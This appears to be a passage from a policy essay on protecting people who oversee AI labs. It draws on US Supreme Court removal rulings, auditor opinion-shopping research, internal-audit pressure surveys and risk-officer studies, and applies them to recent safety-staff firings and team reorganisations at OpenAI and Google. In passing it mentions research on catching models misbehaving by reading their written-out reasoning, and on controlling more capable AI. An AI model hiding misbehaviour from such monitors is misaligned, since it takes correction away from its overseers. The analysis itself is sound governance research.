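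Slower effects would also not appear in the first few months. A new commissioner could change the methods, or cautious staff could stop proposing surveys that might embarrass the government. Accurate figures also become less useful if people no longer believe them. An investor who sees a strong jobs report after the dismissal has to wonder whether the economy has improved or the bureau has become more cautious. A lab that dismisses a safety lead after a warning creates the same doubt about its next favourable system card.

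### The Supreme Court on removal

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether Congress can protect officials from removal by the president. One of them, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Commissioners had seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. He said keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

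The Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who needs officers to help carry out the laws. Voters elect the president but not those officers. If the president cannot remove an officer who uses that power badly, voters cannot fairly hold the president responsible. When the president controls everyone who exercises it, Roberts wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

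Roberts also argued that independence from the president does not free an agency from politics. Agencies still need things from Congress, so an official whom the president cannot remove may become more obedient to legislators. This is a reasonable warning for anyone designing protections for overseers, because whoever controls their budget, access or reappointment can still pressure them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability is valuable but argued that stability and impartiality are constitutional values too. For well over a century, she wrote, Congress and presidents had balanced these aims by protecting members of certain commissions from removal without cause. Presidents could still influence the commissions in ways such as choosing the chair and shaping the budget, and could remove members who neglected their duties. She noted that the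 commission's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next despite this protection.

In her dissent, Sotomayor also argued that fear of removal affects how officials behave. She quoted the 19th-century senator Daniel Webster, who warned that an unrestricted power of removal would breed "pliant subserviancy" and flattery. His warning resembles the worry about AI overseers, but it is a prediction rather than a finding. Sotomayor acknowledged that neither she nor the majority knew whether the benefits or the dangers would be greater, and concluded that elected politicians should decide.

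The ruling probably affects far more than one commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now likely remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies at risk. The majority left open the possibility of protecting offices without executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished investigating and informing from bringing lawsuits. Congress might therefore still be able to protect an official who only reports, but the Court did not decide that.

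### The exception for the Federal Reserve

Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. It was the first such attempt in the bank's 111-year history. A lower court blocked the removal while the case continued, and in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four.

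The majority held that the president had to tell Cook what the evidence was and give her a chance to respond before dismissing her. It also rejected the government's claims that courts could not review the president's reasons and that almost any reason would do. Without a demanding standard, the Court reasoned, a president could use any alleged misstep as a pretext for dismissal, and governors' knowledge of this would influence their decisions about "what to say and how to vote".

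Roberts wrote this opinion too, and justified the different treatment mainly by history. The country's first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, were also free of presidential control, because the founders feared that even suspected political interference would damage trust in the currency. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the Federal Reserve may be the only body that qualifies for this treatment. Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. Fear of dismissal could distort what a nuclear regulator says about a reactor, as well as what a Federal Reserve governor says about inflation.

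Cook's protection has worked better than that of the inspectors general fired in 2025, whom a court refused to reinstate. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that back pay was the only remedy for a wrongly removed governor, so Cook kept her job during the lawsuit. But the court did not decide whether the president had good cause, and Roberts noted that nothing prevented Trump from trying again. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until August 26 to challenge this. Although for-cause protection had not ended the pressure on Cook, it had given her at least another year in office and a chance to answer the charge.

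Both rulings concern how the Constitution divides power within the government, so they do not prevent an AI lab's board from promising its safety lead a fixed term or removal only for cause.

The argument about accountability applies to companies too. If a safety lead can block a launch and nobody can remove that person, shareholders may struggle to tell who is responsible for a costly delay. An overseer who only reports creates less of a problem, because the chief executive still makes the decision. A frank written warning also makes it easier to hold the executive responsible by showing what the executive knew at the time.

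## Company auditors, audit committees and risk officers

Every listed company in the United States must hire an outside auditor to check its accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of the board, rather than management, has had the power to hire and dismiss that auditor. Researchers have decades of records of what auditors wrote, which companies replaced them, and which companies later failed, so they can check whether companies failed after their auditors gave no warning. An AI lab's board can seldom check its own overseers this way.

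### Warning that a client may fail

Company accounts assume that the business will last long enough to use its assets and pay its debts in the normal way. Since 1988, American auditors have had to assess whether there is substantial doubt about this over about the next year. If there is, and management's plans to deal with the problem seem inadequate, the auditor must include a warning, called a going-concern opinion, in the published audit report.

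Auditors have reasons to hesitate before warning that a client may fail. A warning tends to lower the client's share price and credit rating and makes it harder to raise money, so it may help cause the failure it predicts. The client may also respond by hiring a different auditor. But an auditor who gives no warning before a bankruptcy may face lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The standard leaves room for judgement, since it is often hard to say when doubt becomes substantial.

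*Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that only about half of the American public companies that went bankrupt had received a going-concern opinion on their last accounts. One cited study found that the share rose from 40% before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001 to 70% afterwards. This share corresponds to dr (detection times candor) in the all-clear formula, although some companies may have failed too suddenly for anyone to foresee it.

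Better detection alone can't easily explain an increase from 40% to 70% in a few years, so auditors probably became more willing to warn. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just gone out of business, and fear of the same fate could explain much of the change. But Congress was also changing the rules on who could dismiss auditors. Auditors may also have started to warn more companies that went on to survive.

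### Who dismisses the auditor

Before 2002, managers usually controlled the choice of auditor, even at companies that had an audit committee. Sarbanes-Oxley set up a national board to oversee auditors, gave the audit committee the power to choose the auditor, and required all committee members to be independent of management. Desai and colleagues explain why giving this power to an independent committee might protect an auditor who gives bad news. A manager may take a going-concern opinion as criticism of their own ability and want to punish whoever wrote it. Committee members have less reason to take offence because they do not run the business.

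Managers seem to have kept much of their influence in practice. *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited*, a recent study, drew on interviews with 21 partners at the four largest audit firms, who had an average of almost 27 years' experience. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, the partners thought that audit committees had become more diligent and independent, but that the chief executive or finance chief often still had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing. They also said that auditors and managers usually settle contentious questions before the committee hears of them. The magazine CFO reported that Jeffrey Cohen and colleagues had found a similar gap between formal and actual power in an earlier study.

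A lab's board could likewise have the sole right to dismiss the safety lead and still follow the chief executive's advice every time. It is less clear how much this would reduce the safety lead's candor. In an experiment in *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), auditors saw managers as more powerful when managers controlled hiring. Surprisingly, the auditors who saw managers as more powerful were more willing to challenge them.

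Some companies already met the reforms' requirements, while others had to change. *The effect of governance reforms on financial reporting fraud* compared fraud in the two groups. Fraud fell significantly at companies that had to make their whole board more independent. Requiring a fully independent audit committee had a weaker effect, and banning auditors from selling their clients most other services had none. An independent committee may achieve little if the chief executive still dominates the board above it. However, the study measured how often companies committed fraud, which can change without any change in what auditors are willing to report.

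### Protecting auditors who have given a warning

*Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports* (Carcello and Neal, 2003) provides more direct evidence. It examines which companies dismissed their auditor after newly receiving a going-concern opinion from one of the six largest audit firms between 1988 and 1999. This was before Sarbanes-Oxley, when some audit committees were still full of people with ties to the company. Committees with more independent members, more governance expertise and smaller holdings of the company's stock protected auditors better from dismissal.

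The result for stock suggests that independence from management is not enough. A director with a large stake loses money when a warning lowers the share price, and so may share the chief executive's irritation at the warning. Directors who oversee safety at a lab could have the same conflict if they own shares in it.

This comparison does not prove that independent committees caused the protection. Lennox (2002) points out in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* that managers who plan to mislead investors have less reason to set up an independent committee, so companies with such committees may simply have managers who tolerate bad news. The comparison also includes only auditors who gave a warning, so it leaves out any who wrote a clean opinion because they expected a warning to lose them the client.

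Another study by Carcello and Neal, from 2000, comes closer to measuring that kind of silence. According to Lennox, they found that auditors of financially distressed companies gave going-concern opinions more often when the audit committee's members were independent of senior management. If the companies were otherwise similar, some auditors with less independent committees must have been withholding going-concern opinions.

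Research on later years is less encouraging. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and the dismissal of auditors after going-concern reports. It also did not find that accounting expertise or other committee features affected how often auditors gave such reports. The reforms may partly explain this, because they made committees more alike and left researchers with fewer weak ones to compare with the strong ones.

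### Shopping for a better opinion

A company that expects a going-concern opinion can look for an auditor who will not give one, a practice known as opinion shopping. Early American studies found that new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the previous auditors' last ones, and concluded that opinion shopping didn't work. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, showed that this comparison can mislead.

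Suppose 100 struggling companies all received clean opinions last year. This year their present auditors would warn about 80 of them, but new auditors would warn about only 50. If all 100 switch, switching saves 30 companies from a warning. Yet it seems to have backfired, because 50 companies receive warnings and none did the year before.

Lennox instead used each company's finances and previous audit opinion to estimate its chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. Companies that shop successfully for opinions should tend to choose whichever option lowers that chance. British companies followed this pattern, as did American companies in 1996–98. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals among the American companies in that period. By that estimate, most dismissals had other motives, which supports the view that a power of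 removal is mostly used for ordinary reasons.

Dismissals that looked like opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. Lennox suggests that these companies may have waited to see what their auditor was likely to write, needed time to find a more compliant one, or wanted to leave the new auditor less time to detect problems. By the same logic, a lab that reassigns a safety review a week before a launch deserves more suspicion than one that does so between launches.

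Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. But after a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave. Managers may have pushed them out, or the members may have resigned to protect their reputations. Either way, the company lost directors who had objected. So a lab that protects its safety lead by giving the board the power to dismiss them also has to consider who can remove the directors.

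American companies already had to disclose auditor changes promptly, along with any disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions in the previous two years. The profession's rules also required the outgoing auditor to separately notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Lennox expected disclosure to make opinion shopping less attractive in the United States but still found it there, though it might have been more common without these rules.

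Sarbanes-Oxley seems to have reduced opinion shopping only briefly. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) describes a study by Chung, Choi, Sonu and Zang of about 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years. Shopping fell sharply in 2004–2006, then returned to its earlier level. The study classified 57% of the companies as opinion shoppers. Of these, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. Among the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, auditors had given clean opinions to 45% of the shoppers and 19% of the rest.

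The 57% figure probably overstates deliberate shopping. The study inferred motives from behaviour, so a company that was content with its auditor could count as a shopper if staying happened to lower its risk of a warning. This method may also explain part of the gap between 16% and 28%, because it selects companies that made the choice with the lower risk of a warning.

The study's evidence on accuracy is more worrying. Shoppers that switched auditors were more likely than other companies to have misstated their accounts, but shoppers that stayed were not. Chung and colleagues explain that a new auditor has spent money getting to know the client and needs to keep it long enough to recover the cost. Losing the client quickly would also look bad. A safety lead who replaces one the lab has just dismissed may be in a similar position, because they have yet to establish a reputation there and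 know what happened to their predecessor.

Shoppers that switched auditors tended to choose smaller firms, which have less reputation to lose and less money for a court to award to investors. Desai and colleagues found the same preference among distressed American companies in 2004–2015, and also concluded that companies shopped successfully after a going-concern opinion. They cite a 2014 review of the field, however, that found mixed evidence on whether shopping works.

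Companies may also get a different opinion without leaving their audit firm. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) found that American companies avoided going-concern opinions by moving their audit to another office of the same firm. This resembles removal by reorganisation, because nobody loses a job and the firm's name on the report stays the same. But the motive may be innocent. The Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* reports the researchers' conclusion that these clients were mostly looking for larger offices with relevant expertise, which could judge their prospects more accurately. In Spain, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners.

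Fixed terms might help, since a company that must change its auditor every few years has less to gain from dismissing one early. The American audit board considered requiring them, then dropped the idea. One objection, from a former head of the audit firm Deloitte, was that companies could disguise opinion shopping by presenting a voluntary change as an obligatory one. A lab that rotated its safety reviewers could hide a dismissal in the same way, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a reviewer had left on schedule or because of an unwelcome report.

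### Internal auditors

Internal auditors are more like a lab's safety staff than outside auditors are, because they have one employer and examine it from within. In 2015, Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller published a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America, with some follow-up interviews, as the Journal of Accountancy reported. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

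- 54.7% had received an order to omit or modify an important finding at least once.
- 49.0% had received an order not to audit a high-risk area.
- 31.5% had received an order to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

Pressure on auditors ranged from threats of dismissal to cuts in their staff and budgets. An order to stay away from a high-risk area may do the most harm, because the problem is never written up and nobody can later discover the gap by comparing a draft with the published report. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be an order to skip the tests most likely to delay a launch.

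These are the auditors' own accounts, and nobody checked them against documents or asked the executives. "At least once" could mean one incident in a thirty-year career. Some executives may have asked for changes because a finding was wrong or overstated. The survey measured how many audit chiefs received such orders, but not how many obeyed, so it does not show that 54.7% of them suppressed anything.

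But the survey could also understate the problem. Audit chiefs who lost their jobs for refusing an order may have left the profession and so never received the questionnaire. Those who had learned what management wanted would not need an order, and could truthfully report never having received one.

A larger survey, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ethics and Pressure*, dealt with one of these objections by asking about findings that the auditor believed to be valid. Of the 14,518 people surveyed in 166 countries, 23% said they had been instructed to suppress or significantly change such a finding, according to *CFO*, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who wrote the report, added the two figures to give a "pressure score" of 34%, though people may decline to answer for other reasons.

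The lower figure in the global survey is compatible with the North American one, because only 26% of the global respondents were heads of internal audit and 44% were ordinary staff. Executives who want a finding changed will often speak to the head, and the staff may never learn why it disappeared. If labs are similar, a survey of junior testers would miss much of the pressure on the people who edit and sign their reports.

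Both surveys are more than ten years old. *Audit report card*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a more recent survey that asked 373 North American audit leaders about resources. Eighteen per cent had lost staff in 2025, up from 11% in 2024 and close to the 19% of 2009, during the financial crisis. A company may cut its audit team to save money or to weaken it, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

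### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Many banks have a chief risk officer, who watches for dangers across the business and may have to argue against profitable trades. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks that gave this officer more standing lost less in the crisis of 2007–08. They studied 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. The Journal of Finance published the study in 2013.

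Each bank received a score for every year from 1994 to 2009, based on six facts. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

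Banks with higher scores in 2005–06 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns during the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, this fall averaged 4.7%. A one-standard-deviation increase in a bank's score predicted a fall of about 4.1–4.4% instead, depending on the method.

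The result for mortgage-backed securities, which were at the centre of the crisis, was among the less robust. Banks with higher scores seemed at first to own fewer of the riskier kind, but the difference was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks. The study therefore provides little evidence that strong risk officers kept their banks out of these investments.

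Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998 for clues to whether strong risk officers made banks cautious or cautious banks hired strong risk officers. If banks learned from losses, those that suffered most should have strengthened their risk controls most. They did not, and their risk controls scored lower than those of other banks over the following decade. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly stable, and that it shapes both its investments and the power it gives its risk officer.

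But a stable attitude cannot explain the whole result, because when the study compared each bank with itself over time, a rise in the score still predicted lower tail risk the following year. Executives who had become more cautious, though, might have both promoted the risk officer and sold risky assets. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes in attitude did not fully explain the result either. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that attitudes and risk officers both affect risk and that their effects are very difficult to separate, so the size of any effect that risk officers had remains uncertain.

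The score does not include who could dismiss the risk officer. If the effect is real, a bank may benefit from a well-paid, senior risk officer without protecting that person's tenure, which supports the case for keeping overseers removable. However, high pay also gives the officer more to lose from dismissal. The study also suggests that appointing a risk officer is not enough. All of the banks had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40% in 1994, but many still took heavy losses.

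### From company accounts to AI models

The evidence on audit committees suggests that giving a lab's board the power to dismiss the safety lead would work best if the directors were independent of management, owned little stock and made the decision themselves. A lab could also commit to announcing a safety lead's departure along with any unresolved disagreement, and let the departing lead give a separate account to a regulator. Secrets would limit what the lab or the departing lead could publish, but a regulator could receive the details in confidence.

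Auditors can also rely on shared professional standards, which a lab cannot create by changing who can dismiss its staff. When a client objects to a warning, the auditor can reply that the standards require it and that another competent auditor should reach a similar conclusion. A lab's testers mostly have to appeal to the lab's own safety framework, which management can rewrite. Competent testers can also disagree about a model, so an executive who wants a second opinion may find an honest one that is more favourable.

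Liability gives auditors a reason to resist their clients. Investors can sue an auditor who stayed silent before a bankruptcy, and regulators can bring charges. *Auditor Independence* (2024) recounts, for example, that in 2021 the SEC charged Ernst & Young and three of its partners with misconduct over their independence. Companies shopping for a favorable audit opinion prefer smaller firms, which suggests that liability matters, since auditors with less to lose seem more accommodating. An AI tester who leaves a danger out of a report rarely faces a personal penalty, and any lawsuit would probably be against the lab.

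Bankruptcy also gives auditors an agreed test of failure that is public and dated. It often comes soon after the audit, so anyone can check whether the auditor gave a warning. By Maskin and Tirole's reasoning, this quick feedback should make even auditors with insecure positions more honest, but AI labs can seldom expect such feedback on the gravest dangers.

Even with all this support, auditors gave no warning before about half of the bankruptcies. Overseers at a lab have less of this support, so they may need protection from dismissal more than auditors do. But protection might also achieve less at a lab, because testers would still have no accepted standard to cite and the board would still not know which warnings had been right.

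A going-concern opinion is also public, and it starts to damage the client when investors read it. Most warnings at a lab stay internal, so executives have less reason to punish an overseer than a company has to replace its auditor. People who write system cards are in a position closer to an auditor's, because customers, regulators and competitors will read what they publish.

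## Firings, reorganisations and resignations at AI labs

AI labs keep most warnings internal, so outsiders usually learn how a lab treats its overseers only when one of them leaves. Since 2020, labs have dismissed several people who worked on safety or ethics, and others have resigned and criticised their former employers. OpenAI alone has closed or reorganised five safety-related teams. These cases are the most direct evidence about overseers at labs, but labs and former staff disagree about many of them, and job security would have made a difference in only some.

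### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Korbak had researched why this was becoming harder with OpenAI's newest models. Both men took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Balesni was also trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

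OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not disclose what the three had done. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

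The researchers denied wrongdoing, and their accounts suggest that OpenAI had a different complaint about each of them. Korbak said the company told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues said the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while the investigation was under way. The letter says Balesni discussed his work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

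According to Wang, OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. If her account is complete, colleagues could learn from her dismissal to hide their mistakes. But OpenAI alleged several violations across the group, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it had other evidence against her.

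Three weeks later, on October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported some of the company's evidence, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI's security staff had reportedly asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the app Signal, with messages set to disappear. OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, but it said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

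The disappearing Signal messages support OpenAI's case more than its general statements do. A company that shares secrets with its safety staff needs some way to check where those secrets go, and it cannot check messages that have disappeared. But their use does not show that anyone passed on confidential information. Many people in the industry use Signal out of habit, and the researchers cannot use the deleted messages to prove that their conversations were harmless.

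The most important claim in Korbak and colleagues' letter is that the way OpenAI handled and described the dismissals made former colleagues who stayed at the company afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a month earlier. OpenAI's denial is about motive, so it doesn't address this claim. Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues if nobody explains it. The company may have good reasons not to explain, such as protecting the privacy of the people involved, avoiding a lawsuit, or keeping the information secret.

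The evidence that those who stayed were afraid is weak. The letter gives no example of anyone withholding a finding, and its authors, who had just lost their jobs, had an obvious interest in showing that the decision did harm. But they had been talking to colleagues, and they asked OpenAI for a clear written statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could easily provide if it disagreed with them.

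They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to cut METR's access. It has not done so so far, and in November it chose METR as one of the outside evaluators to work inside the company. But employees may now talk to those evaluators less freely than Korbak did, and the evaluators are probably the only outsiders who could notice.

### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

Timnit Gebru's disputed departure from Google in December 2020 was similar in several ways. Gebru co-led a team that studied the ethics of AI and had written a paper with several colleagues on the risks of large language models, which were becoming important to Google's business. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She asked how they had reached that decision and said she would arrange a date to leave if they would not meet her conditions. Google replied that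 it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues.

Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran the company's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it too late for a proper internal review. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

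Gebru and her co-authors published the paper in March 2021, and the dispute made it famous, so her removal did not suppress that warning. The effect of her removal on other papers is harder to trace. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for research on sensitive topics and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. This is more direct evidence of softened reports than her departure, and the softening came through editing, which does not require anyone to lose a job.

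In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Silicon UK noted at the time that it was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that he was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. That alliance is a third possible reason for his dismissal, besides leaking and unwelcome warnings.

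In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against foreign spies were far too weak, had shared it with some directors, and had received a formal warning for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company told him that the memo was the reason it had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that raising security concerns had led to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, qualified the details as true "at least according to Leopold".

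In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

In each of these cases except Gebru's, the lab said it had dismissed the person for misconduct. For-cause protection allows dismissal for misconduct, so it might not have saved any of these jobs. But it would have forced the lab to show its evidence to somebody, much as the Supreme Court required of the president in Lisa Cook's case. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they heard rumours of an allegation about a memo meant for the board, but that OpenAI never put the allegation to them. It may have played no part in the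 decision, but they had no way to find out.

A firing can be retaliatory even if the employee did break the rules, because a company may look harder for breaches by people who annoy it. An investigator could check for this by comparing how the lab treats the same conduct in employees who have raised no concerns. Suppose that forty people at a lab discuss work with outsiders on an unapproved app, and only the three who work on safety lose their jobs. That would suggest retaliation. The case would be much weaker if the lab had also dismissed two sales managers for the same thing. The labs have the records needed for this comparison, and a board committee could ask for them.

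Three of the disputes were partly about what overseers shared with people outside the company, or whether they could publish. Such disputes may be hard to avoid, because safety researchers often need outside experts to check their results, while people who work on advertising rarely do. Overseers therefore come close to breaking confidentiality rules more often than their colleagues, and vague rules put them at the most risk. Even overseers who can be removed only for cause have reason to worry if nobody can tell in advance what counts as cause.

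### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's directors looked like some of the most secure overseers in the industry. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors had no vote on who sat on its board, and only the directors could choose or remove members. They could also dismiss the chief executive, and on November 17 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

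Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Three of the four directors who voted against him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board as part of the settlement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he was concerned about the company's culture before these events, but that losing three safety-focused directors more or less settled the matter for him.

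OpenAI's directors gave way, although nobody had the legal power to dismiss them, because the people they oversaw could take the staff, and with them most of the company's value, somewhere else. Employees had money at stake, since many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. But many also seem to have sincerely believed that the board had made a terrible mistake, and the directors gave them little reason to think otherwise, because they never publicly explained how Altman had misled the board.

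In 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, whose members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic. If her account is accurate, it fits Adams and Ferreira's model, which predicts that chief executives share less information with independent boards.

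A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the events reached a different conclusion. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct had not required dismissal. Outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning because the inquiry produced no written report, as Tech Brew noted in its account of a New Yorker investigation. Tech Brew also says that Altman's allies have since filled the board.

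The episode can also support the case for removability. Overseers who make a drastic decision without explaining it ask for a lot of trust, and the employees' revolt held the directors to account when no formal procedure could. If the directors could not have been removed, OpenAI might have lost nearly all its staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have had no authority over them.

### Teams that closed or moved

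OpenAI has reorganised its safety work often enough that accounts of it differ on what to include. Gizmodo compared leading safety at the company to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. The main changes since 2024 are these:

| Team | Its work | What happened to its leaders | What happened to its work or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, closed May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | Both had resigned | Other research teams took over |
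| AGI Readiness, closed October 2024 | Advice on preparing for human-level AI | Resigned | Staff moved to other teams or left |
| Mission Alignment, closed by February 2026 | Promoting the company's stated mission | Became "chief futurist", then left | Seven employees moved to other teams |
| Safety systems, moved July 2026 | Safeguards and tests for new models | Left as the company restructured | Now under a vice-president for research and safety |
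| Preparedness, split by August 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risks | Moved to research on self-improving AI | Divided by subject among senior staff |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after the team's leaders had left, so the closure cannot explain their departures. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team received only about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI still had most of the four years left to make up the difference when the team closed, but it had started slowly. A company can keep a safety team in place while leaving it short of resources, and a rule against dismissing the team's members would not prevent that.

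The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker example of removal by reorganisation than the team's name suggests. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Promoting a mission is different from testing models for dangers, although The Next Web describes the team as the successor to Superalignment. Closing the team may have removed a voice in internal debates without removing an overseer.

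OpenAI's Preparedness team was an overseer, since it worked out whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and how to contain them. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in 2024. When his successor stepped down in 2025, a spokesperson said several teams now shared the work. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He held the job for about five months before OpenAI divided up the work again.

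OpenAI described the latest change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company disputes that the team has gone, and says the specialists in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's original article had said that no single team still had an overall view of the risks, which matters if a model has several moderate risks that are worse in combination.

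OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics left while people were leaving all over the company. TNW cites a count of twelve executives who left in 2026, including the former operating chief and a chief revenue officer who stayed for eight months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to strategy, as co-founder Greg Brockman built a new leadership team to compete with Anthropic for business customers. Because the people in charge of revenue and operations left in the same period, the safety and ethics exits look less like a purge of critics than they would in a list of safety departures alone.

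### The case for embedding safety staff

OpenAI put safety under a research executive in July 2026 so that safety staff would influence models and launches earlier. A problem found during training may be easy to fix, but finding the same problem a week before launch puts the tester in conflict with everyone waiting for the product. Staff who sit with the engineers also hear about changes that nobody would think to mention to a separate department.

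TNW adds that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget about them. The people who write the team's assessments may also know less about a model than those who built it. By this argument, dividing biology and cybersecurity specialists among the teams that build models lets them work alongside the people who can act on their analysis.

In the all-clear formula, embedding could raise d, the share of dangers that overseers detect, but lower r, the share of those that they report. An embedded tester who objects to a launch disappoints close colleagues and probably the manager who decides on promotions. Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, was at least responsible for safety alone. Mia Glaese, to whom the teams now report, is also responsible for research and has to weigh a delay against her own department's goals.

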